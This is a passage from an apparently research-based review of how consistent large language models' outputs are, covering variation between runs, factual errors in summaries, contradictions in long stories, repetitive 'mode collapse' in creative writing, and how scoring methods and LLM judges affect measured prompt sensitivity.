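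Giulianelli and colleagues then sampled ten texts per input from each model and computed

$$\Delta(x) = \bar{d}_{\text{model}}(x) - \bar{d}_{\text{human}}(x)$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between two texts for input $x$. A positive value means that the model's texts varied more than people's. The values were mostly far below zero for translation and somewhat below zero for simplification. For stories and dialogue they were moderately above zero. The models, in other words, exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of task. They were more uniform than people where the source fixed the content and more scattered where it didn't. Changing the sampling method made little difference in most cases.

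Ten translators put "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while the model's ten translations all used the same wording. When a speaker in one conversation had to take a business call, people all replied with some version of "sure, go ahead", but one of the model's replies was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". The model's replies in dialogue varied more than people's because more of them were unacceptable, often because they were fluent but didn't suit the conversation.

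That link doesn't always hold, and Giulianelli and colleagues warn against relying on it. Outputs can be as varied as human writing and still be unusable. In another conversation, the model's replies to a marriage proposal were about as varied as people's, but several were incoherent, and one was "If you want to have a hug?"

Responses to one story prompt suggest that how open a task is depends partly on what the writer knows. The prompt asked a forum's users to write entries in a history book about a fictional world and to make their entries fit together. They could read one another's entries, so their stories were fairly similar. GPT-2 had only the prompt, and its stories varied much more. Similarly, the office worker knows whether she ever met Daniel's mother, while the model has to guess.

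These models are now history. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the experiment cut its stories off at 100 tokens. The finding that models vary too much on stories probably no longer holds, since current models tend to return much the same story. The finding for constrained tasks has held up better. Summarisation wasn't among the four tasks, but *References Matter* (2025) made a similar comparison for it and found that summaries by different models varied far less than summaries by different people, especially in meaning and sentence structure. (That comparison was between models, though, and not between runs of one model.)

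### Repeated summaries and repeated answers

The closest study to a direct comparison comes from finance. In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) ran each task 50 times. GPT-4o-mini summarised 1,000 sections of company reports in which managers discuss results, and 1,000 investor presentations. For open-ended writing, GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered 1,000 questions from financial analysts as if they were the company's executives. The prompts contained no examples.

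The invented answers and the summaries both had an average similarity in meaning above 0.94, where 1 means identical. If openness strongly increased variation, the invented answers should have been much less stable than the summaries. Length varied more than meaning, with word counts differing by 8 to 15% on average.

This result weakens but doesn't refute the claim that open-ended outputs must vary more than summaries. An analyst's question about profit margins leaves a model much less freedom than a request for a story, and an executive's answer follows a familiar formula. The measure may also be too coarse to distinguish the tasks, because two answers about the same company's margins will have similar meanings even if only one promises growth. Wang and Wang measured only stability, so their results don't show whether each text was correct or acceptable. The models they tested have also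 been superseded.

*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), which tested somewhat newer models, supports the same conclusion. Three models each wrote 20 exercise plans for each of six patients at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 never produced the same text twice in 120 attempts, but the content of its plans stayed stable. Only 27.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs were unique, so much of its apparent consistency came from repeating the same text. All three models included safety advice almost every time.

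These exercise plans had no source text, but the patient's details and the conventions of the profession seem to have constrained them much as a source text would. A condolence note also has strong conventions, so it may be closer to an exercise plan than to a short story. The safety advice is one of the few pieces of evidence here on acceptability, because a plan either meets that requirement or doesn't. But it is only one requirement, and a plan can contain a warning and still be wrong for the patient.

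Summaries look much less steady when researchers check their facts. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had three small models summarise 32 news articles, 32 medical papers and 32 Indian court judgments 100 times each. They used the same prompt every time, and it prohibited new information and personal opinions. One automatic score compared each summary with a human-written reference summary. Another estimated how well the source document supported the summary's facts. The table gives the results for one news article, with the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) in brackets.

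| Model | Similarity to the reference summary | Factual agreement with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.48 (0.29) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.63 (0.03) | 0.12 (0.19) |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.63 (0.04) | 0.33 (0.23) |

The similarity scores barely changed, while the factual scores varied widely. The same was true of the other news articles. A summary can evidently keep the right subject and tone while its accuracy changes from one run to the next.

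Bhatnagar and colleagues also report a stability coefficient, which is 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest of the 100 scores. For Gemma's factual scores on this article it was 0.006, which means that Gemma's best and worst summaries were at opposite ends of the scale. A single very bad summary is enough to lower the coefficient, and it tends to fall as researchers add runs. But the spread isn't only due to outliers, since the middle half of Gemma's factual scores still covered about half the scale.

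It is harder to say how many of the summaries were wrong, because the factual score comes from another model, which may give a faithful summary a low score for its wording. Bhatnagar and colleagues say its behaviour needs investigation. Factual scores were steadier for the medical papers and judgments than for the short news articles, but the researchers suspect this steadiness is misleading. The three models that wrote the summaries are also far smaller than those behind most commercial products, which probably make fewer errors. Still, each model's factual scores varied widely even though its prompt included the full article and explicit instructions to add nothing.

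### Contradictions in long stories

The fault in note E is a contradiction within one text, not a difference between runs. Researchers have tested this kind of consistency most thoroughly on long fiction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, wrote 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their breakdown by task covers 1,990 of them:

- 748 "generation" prompts, which give only a minimal plot
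- 429 "continuation" prompts, which ask the model to carry on from an opening
- 419 "expansion" prompts, which supply a fairly complete outline
- 394 "completion" prompts, which fix the beginning and the ending

OpenAI's o4-mini then searched the stories for contradictions, such as a character whose eyes change from blue to green. It picked out suspect passages, compared them in pairs and quoted both sides of each conflict. Li and colleagues counted contradictions per 10,000 words to avoid penalising longer stories.

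| Model | Generation | Continuation | Expansion | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.670 | 0.387 | 0.498 | 0.402 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.795 | 0.325 | 0.382 | 0.465 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.584 | 0.522 | 0.653 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.776 | 0.389 | 0.912 | 0.708 |

Writing from a minimal prompt produced the highest rate of contradictions for 21 of the 33 systems tested. If the type of prompt made no difference, we would expect this for only about eight. This is the best support for the claim that open-ended writing is acceptable less often, at least if a contradiction makes a story unacceptable.

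However, 12 systems did not do worst on generation. Six did worst on expansion, five on completion and one on continuation. GPT-5, which made the fewest contradictions overall, did worst when the prompt fixed both the beginning and the end, perhaps because a fixed ending is one more thing for the story to contradict. Extra constraints evidently reduce contradictions in some models and increase them in others.

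Li and colleagues also assigned each source story to a task according to its structure and content, so the four groups of prompts came from different stories, and the generation prompts may have involved harder plots. A fairer test would turn the same story into all four kinds of prompt. The constrained prompts contain far less than a full source text. One continuation prompt, for example, describes an opening scene from an online game and asks for a story that starts there. The benchmark therefore compares very open tasks with slightly less open ones, and comparing stories with summaries could give a different result.

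The counts are probably too low. To test the method, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. The automatic checker found 55% of them, and 88% of the passages it flagged were real contradictions. Two professional web novelists found fewer than one in five. If people overlook most contradictions in a long story, many readers will accept stories that the benchmark marks as faulty, and whether a story counts as acceptable will depend on who checks it.

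The study also offers a possible link between differing more and failing more often. For two Qwen models, Li and colleagues measured the entropy of each next-token choice, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. In the customer-service example from the first section, it rises from 0.69 bits at temperature 0.5 to 1.39 bits at temperature 1. When entropy is high, repeated runs are more likely to choose different tokens. In the smaller Qwen model's stories, passages with contradictions averaged 1.28 bits, compared with 1.07 for the whole text. In the larger model's stories, they averaged 1.28 bits, compared with 1.14 for the whole text.

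So contradictions were more common where two runs would most easily diverge. If open-ended tasks raise entropy, they could increase both variation between runs and contradictions. This is only a correlation in two related models, and the differences are modest. A passage may have high entropy simply because it introduces new names and numbers, which are also the easiest details to get wrong.

For most of the error types examined, the story established a fact about a fifth of the way through and contradicted it roughly a third to halfway through. By then, the model has written thousands of words that the rest of the story must be consistent with. They act as a kind of source text, so a long story becomes more constrained as it goes on.

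A short letter gives a model far less to contradict. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rate of 0.52 contradictions per 10,000 words, a 30-word note would contain one about once in 640 attempts. This estimate is unreliable because it applies a result for long stories to a very short letter. Still, it suggests that the kind of failure in note E is unusual for a recent model, and that slogans are a bigger risk for the office worker.

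### What a source text leaves open

A source text fixes the facts of a summary but doesn't determine which ones to include. One summary of the canteen memo might mention only the closure, and another might add the discount. Both are accurate, but the second is more useful to an employee planning her lunches. Longer sources offer much more to choose from. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared human and model summaries of novels. A model's summary and a human summary of the same novel shared only slightly more exact wording than human summaries of two different novels. The models also spread their attention over the story differently from the writers of the Wikipedia summaries.

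These differences between people and models show that even summarising a whole novel leaves a lot of freedom, though not that one model would select different scenes on each run. Models seem to use little of that freedom. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human summaries had a more varied vocabulary than model summaries on every dataset, and that the models' style was similar across model families. Summaries can be consistent because the source determines their content or because models have similar habits, and only the first gives a reader reason to trust the content.

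If a source text makes a task more reliable by determining its content, correcting grammar should be among the safest writing tasks, because nearly every word of the answer is already in the source. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay by hand after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction ranging from expanding the essay to making minimal edits or correcting only the grammar.

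The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but they occurred even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the reason but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

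Other changes were less dramatic but more widespread. When asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and used 40 to 87% more adjectives. People's own revisions typically changed the count of any part of speech by less than 5%. An essay that loses half its pronouns has probably lost many of the student's phrases like "I think" and "my family", even if all its claims remain.

Models that received the expert's comments with an instruction to fix only the grammar had conflicting guidance, because the comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording. These models may have changed the argument because a comment suggested it. But the students, who had the same comments and could change whatever they liked, changed less. Without the comments, the models altered the emotional tone of the essays even more. The comments are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though they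 may well explain some individual changes.

These edits resemble the five copies of note B in the table at the start of this section. The models were consistent in that they pushed different essays in the same direction, but their edits often changed the meaning when they were supposed to preserve it. A user who ran the same grammar request several times might see little variation and wrongly conclude that the edit was safe.

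### How far a source text helps

A source text seems to make answers more consistent to the extent that it settles the question being asked. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times, each time in a fresh conversation. Answers to factual questions, such as those about the paper's publication details, had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for descriptive questions about the data and 0.55 for questions requiring a justification.

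The model and the paper stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference. Length may account for some of it, since a publication reference has only a few possible wordings and a justification has many. Eight runs on one paper are also a small sample. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence better than a sharp division between summaries and open-ended writing does. Even within a summary, explaining why something matters leaves more room for variation than repeating a date. A condolence note becomes more constrained when the office worker adds that she never met Daniel's mother but often heard him talk about her.

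The more reliable benefit of a source text is that it makes errors easier to find. Anyone with the canteen memo can see that "staff will eat free at the café" is wrong, but if a model writes that the office worker will always remember the mother's laugh, only the office worker can tell that it's false. A user who checks her outputs may benefit more from being able to find errors than from a small difference in error rates. If she doesn't check, a wrong summary may be more dangerous than a clumsy letter, because a confidently worded sentence about dates and discounts gives no sign that it is wrong.

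A source text also doesn't correct a model's misunderstanding of the task. Given three slogans as examples, a model might summarise the canteen memo as "Canteen closed. Appetite open.", which has roughly the right content in a useless form. In the experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues, one mismatched example was enough to ruin an older model's accuracy on financial sentiment. That task has only three possible answers, so it should have been almost immune if openness were the main cause of such failures.

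## The view that current models vary too little

The office worker's five notes differed too much, but five short stories from a current model often share a setting, a plot and even a hero's name. On this view, repetition is now the main fault in open-ended writing, and the widely varying stories that Giulianelli and colleagues got from GPT-2 are no longer typical. Researchers call this fault homogeneity, or "mode collapse" when a model puts most of its probability on a few of many good answers.

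### Ten requests, fewer than three answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, gave 20 models each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and counted how many different answers each model produced. They wrote 100 prompts themselves and took another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, choosing requests with many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". Two answers counted as different only if someone who had read one would gain from reading the other, so the same story with new character names didn't count. A small model trained on 1,000 human judgements decided which answers were different. The paper gives this model's accuracy on 100 further pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

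| Model | Different answers in ten | Usefulness score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The usefulness score rates the quality of each answer but gives no credit for repeats. The small Llama model gave the most varied answers and still scored below GPT-4o, so its answers must have been much worse on average.

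Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. But one person asked eight times would probably name the same car each time. The benchmark holds a single model to the standard of varying as much as a group of people, which suits a novelist looking for ideas better than an office worker who needs one good note.

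These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of models from about the same period. The researchers sent 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs, whereas randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

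A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how responses with different ideas would score. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this by pairing responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much of the score comes from answering the same request.

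Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 topics. The average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, so by this measure newer models repeat themselves about as much as older ones. When the topic was time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody has yet collected a matching set of human metaphors to show whether the models' range is narrower.

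### Elara Voss and the lighthouse keeper

Names avoid this difficulty because their use by human writers is easy to check. Max Read, writing in the newsletter *Read Max* in 2025, found no person or fictional character called Elara Voss from before 2023. By the time he wrote, Amazon listed 62 books credited to an author of that name, and hundreds more self-published books had a character with that name, typically a scientist close to a breakthrough. Read expected the next generation of models to drop the name.

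In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using five versions of the request "Write a story". "Elara" appeared in 13.1% of the stories, "Elias" in 26.5% and "lighthouse" in 51.2%, and 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words. "Elara" hardly occurs in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, so the models can't be repeating a favourite name of human novelists.

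In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models for fictional experts and found that "Elara Voss" appeared in at most 23% of responses from any GPT version. Claude's usual name, Elena Vasquez, fell from 66% of responses in Sonnet 4 to 6% in Sonnet 4.6. With 30 prompts per version, only large changes like this one are informative. The researchers attribute the fall to deliberate suppression, though other changes in training could also explain it. Claude had an earlier default, Elena Rodriguez, so the loss of one name doesn't prove that a model has become more inventive.

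The name Elara has a different source from Sarah, which appeared in Wordcraft's hidden examples. Hamilton and Mimno's prompts contained no examples or names, so Elara and Elias came from the models' training.

### How training on preferences can narrow the outputs

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They usually train it next on sample answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From these choices the developer fits a reward, a score that predicts which answers people will prefer. The final step adjusts the model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In theory, the best solution is

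$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability for a text $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When $\beta$ is small, slight preferences have large effects. If one condolence note has a reward 0.3 higher than another and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 20 ($e^3$).

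Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a further cause, which they call typicality bias. They argue that people favour familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. The reward then contains the text's true value plus a bonus for being probable, $r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

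Among equally good texts, only the first factor matters. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, so the most likely texts become even more likely, much as they do at a low temperature.

Suppose the starting model could write three equally good notes for Daniel, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.3, then $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Two runs would then produce the same note 64% of the time, up from 38%, although no note has improved.

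The value of 0.6 is realistic, though the other numbers are invented. *Verbalized Sampling* examined 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers may still differ in clarity, and clear writing is often predictable, so some of the apparent bias could be a sound preference for clearer answers.

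Preference training had a smaller role in a study that measured variety after each training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared saved versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, while Instruct answers directly. The table shows how much variety of meaning changed, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

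| Version | Training on sample answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

In both versions, most of the loss of variety came before the preference stage. Think's sample answers came from only two other models. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and regained some variety when its developers trained it on answers from more sources, which suggests that a narrow set of sample answers causes much of the loss. Preference training may still be partly responsible, because it may already have narrowed the models that wrote the sample answers.

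Hamilton and Mimno looked for the lighthouse stories in OLMo 3's training data. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference training and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. The share rises with each stage, but even 10.9% is far too low to explain why most of the model's own stories contain these words. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but haven't tested, that models learn to avoid the adult content and copyrighted characters common in the other stories.

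Narrowing is not inevitable either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question match. On survey questions, three of four small models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming tasks, the similarity between a model's solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some models varied more than people did. Further training on human answers moved the models towards the human level from both directions. Results for stories might differ, since a survey answer is a choice from a short list.

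Less varied writing can also be judged better. Karouzos and colleagues found that both finished versions of OLMo 3 wrote much less varied stories than the base model, yet an LLM judge preferred the finished versions' stories in over 97% of comparisons.

### What users and developers can do about it

The obvious remedy is a higher temperature. If temperature acted on whole texts, setting it to $\gamma$ would restore the starting model's variety among equally good texts, but it would also weaken the factor that favours good texts from $e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$ to $e^{r_{\text{true}}/(\beta\gamma)}$. Real decoders apply temperature to one token at a time, which also risks making the text incoherent. Even at a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are improbable compared with the most likely one, Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity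 above 0.8.

If a model doesn't accept a temperature setting, users can't raise it for variety or lower it for repeatability, so they have to rely on the prompt, the number of runs and the choice of model.

Prompts can increase variety considerably. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for several answers with their probabilities, which increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer. Most of that gain may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers and found it no better overall. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities lowered its coverage of the possible answers from 92.8% to 87.2% in one prompt format and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% in another. In NoveltyBench, three models roughly matched the variety of the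 eight researchers once the conversation included the models' earlier answers and a request for something different.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested newer models on stories, unusual uses for objects, and slogans. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make each response stand out from others the same task might produce. The average difference in meaning rose by 0.04 to 0.06 (on a scale where 0 means identical), and automatic quality scores rose too. Having the model plan five broad directions first and then write separate responses for each worked better.

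Adding varied material to the prompt also makes outputs more varied. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that individual author biographies reduced the similarity of AI-written fiction from 0.682 to 0.580. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put random words before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". Over 100 runs, the typical number of different names from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 16 to 17 or 18. Both methods rely on prompt sensitivity because they send a different prompt each time, so the output distribution for any single prompt stays as narrow as before.

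Developers can change a model's output distribution through training. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (*CreativeInstruct*, 2026) trained models to switch to a looser style, closer to a base model's, at suitable points in a text. Human judges found the results more creative than the original model's in 70.3% of comparisons. But automatic scores for relevance to the prompt fell for all five models tested, in one case from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. A novelist might accept that trade-off, but the office worker would be more likely to get an original note that doesn't fit the request.

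### Repetition and failure together

None of this refutes the view that examples can point a model to the wrong task. A model could write ten nearly identical condolence notes that all leave out Daniel's name or, worse, ten nearly identical slogans. Most of the tests of repetition also used requests without examples, so they never created a conflict like the one between three example slogans and a request for a condolence note.

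Narrowing might make a wrong guess more consistent. Suppose the model could produce only one note and one slogan, which annotators rated equally good, and gave the slogan a probability of one third. With $\gamma$ at 3, that probability would fall to one ninth. If it had started at two thirds, it would rise to eight ninths. In practice, annotators would surely mark down a slogan sent to a grieving colleague, which should counteract this effect. Where a failure becomes nearly certain, a user who checks a single output will probably catch it.

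The view is a stronger argument against the idea that open-ended writing is bound to be unstable. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, 16 stories from the base models contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones, while 16 from the finished models contained about 2.6. The average over all 15 tasks fell from 3.4 to 1.8. Stories from the finished models still vary more than most of their other outputs, but much less than the base models' stories did. These figures don't show whether fewer of the stories are acceptable.

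Researchers could test whether users now see less instability than in 2022 by running a fixed set of prompts, including some whose examples don't match the request, 100 times each on models from 2022 and today, at the settings ordinary users had. Judges who didn't know which model wrote which text would check every output against the same requirements. A lower failure rate would suggest that users now see less instability, but greater similarity between outputs would not be enough on its own. Old chat logs could show how often people repeated a request, but people may ask again because the answer was bad or just because they want another idea.

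## The view that scoring methods exaggerate the instability

On this view, models are more consistent than published results suggest, because common scoring methods mark acceptable answers as wrong when only their wording or layout has changed.

Suppose a program scored the office worker's five notes by comparing each one with note A. One common measure is the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Programs usually ignore capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Note C, a good note, shares eight words with note A and scores 0.34. Note E, which contradicts itself, shares six and scores 0.31. Both slogans score 0. The scores would separate the slogans from the other notes, but the good note would score about the same as the faulty one. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that the prompt had worked once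 in five runs, when it had worked twice.

### How a correct answer gets a low score

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of error explains much of the prompt sensitivity other researchers have reported. One of their benchmarks consists of questions about stories, with answers graded by F1 score. If the correct answer is "50 years", a model that writes "Fifty years" gets only 0.5. A prompt change that leads the model to write numbers as words would therefore look like a loss of ability.

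Multiple-choice tests often use likelihood scoring, in which a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and picks the highest, rather than reading a written answer. One prompt in the study includes an instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction might give 97% of its probability to "I" as the first token. If the program looks only at the letters A to D at that point, it ranks them by their shares of the remaining 3%. Those shares may have little to do with the option the model would have gone on to name, so the model can lose marks for following the instruction.

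To measure the effect, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The questions stayed the same, but the templates varied the instructions and, for multiple choice, the labels on the options and the requested form of reply. The researchers scored the results with the usual methods, where these existed, and with an LLM judge, a language model that received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer and decided whether the two answers matched.

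The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under likelihood scoring, a small Gemma 2 model's accuracy ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 under likelihood scoring to 0.005 with the LLM judge.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under different templates. They calculated a rank correlation for each pair of templates, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and averaged it over all pairs.

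| Benchmark | Questions | Usual scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice, school science | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Multiple choice, elementary science | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice, graduate-level science | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Short answers about stories | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Maths problems | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows compare the same four open models. Using the judge made the rankings steadier on all three benchmarks, but a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA means they still changed a lot. Some of these changes may not matter, since models of similar ability can swap places after a tiny change in accuracy.

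MATH scores were stable under both scoring methods because the benchmark's usual scoring program recognises equivalent expressions. Its prompts were also few-shot, and the researchers changed the examples along with the wording. This part of the study is the closest to the office worker's situation, and the result is somewhat reassuring. But the examples showed the same task that the model then had to do, whereas hers show a different task.

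The models in this study are no longer current, and the scoring problem is even older. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama 2, from 2023, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Scoring errors may therefore have affected other early experiments. In the cross-task tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, for example, a judge of correctness would probably have accepted the answers that gave the correct option's text instead of its letter.

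### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Three students checked the judge's work. For each benchmark, they marked 600 answers that one model gave to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all correct or all wrong. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA.

Requiring all twelve verdicts to match is a demanding standard. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the usual verdict on its question, only about 73% of questions would meet it ($0.974^{12} \approx 0.73$). Even so, for more than a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right.

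Such changes can cancel out in a benchmark average. A model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly under each of two templates, but not the same 60. Someone choosing between models can reasonably ignore this. The office worker has only one request, so she can't tell from a steady average over many requests whether rewording hers will spoil the result.

### Tasks without a right answer

All six benchmarks had right answers, including the three that Hua and colleagues call open-ended. In those three, the models could write freely but had to produce a short phrase, a name or the solution to a maths problem. The judge's standard instructions were to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer. That makes sense for a quiz, but tone, length and form are much of what makes a condolence note acceptable. The study also ran each prompt only once, with greedy decoding, so its results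 reveal little about how much outputs vary when the prompt stays the same.

A lenient judge can miss real failures, just as a rigid program can report false ones. A judge that checked only whether a text expresses sympathy for the death of a mother might pass note D. If a judge passed all five notes, their consistency score under the formula from Rabanser and colleagues would rise from 0.04 to 1.

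Scoring errors can also make a consistent prompt look unstable. Suppose a prompt always produces acceptable notes, but the judge wrongly rejects one in ten at random. Over many runs, the measured success rate would be 90% and the consistency score would be 0.64.

The scoring argument applies to notes A and C, which a word-matching program would treat as very different, but it doesn't explain notes B and D, because anyone can see that they are slogans.

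### Whether a judge gives the same verdict twice

An LLM judge that replaces rigid scoring should give the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models as judges three times each on identical prompts. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges decided whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. When they chose between two chatbots' answers in open-ended conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

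Turning off sampling should make a judge more repeatable, but it didn't make the judges more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen 3 agreed with human labels 79.4% of the time in a single run with sampling, 79.2% without it, and 80.6% by majority vote over three runs. These figures give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. The other two judges showed the same pattern.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models as judges. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair of answers. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

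These figures probably overstate the problem for most uses. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and if notes A and C are both acceptable, a judge that switches between them does no harm. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so some verdicts may have changed because the judge favored whichever answer came first. The least stable verdicts were mostly on coding, writing and reasoning, but with only 29 tasks the differences between categories could be due to chance.

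Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, respond directly to Hua and colleagues by asking how sensitive the judges themselves are to wording. They gave 25 judges, many of them recent but none from OpenAI, the same prompt twice and then a reworded version. Subtracting one rate of agreement from the other separates the effect of the wording from the judge's ordinary inconsistency:

$$\text{effect of rewording} = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on the same wording}$$

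When the wording stayed the same, agreement ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the judge and the task. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The loss was only 3 to 6 points when they checked a statement's accuracy, picked the more relevant of two passages or picked the better of two responses. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time with the same wording and 79.2% of the time with a new one.

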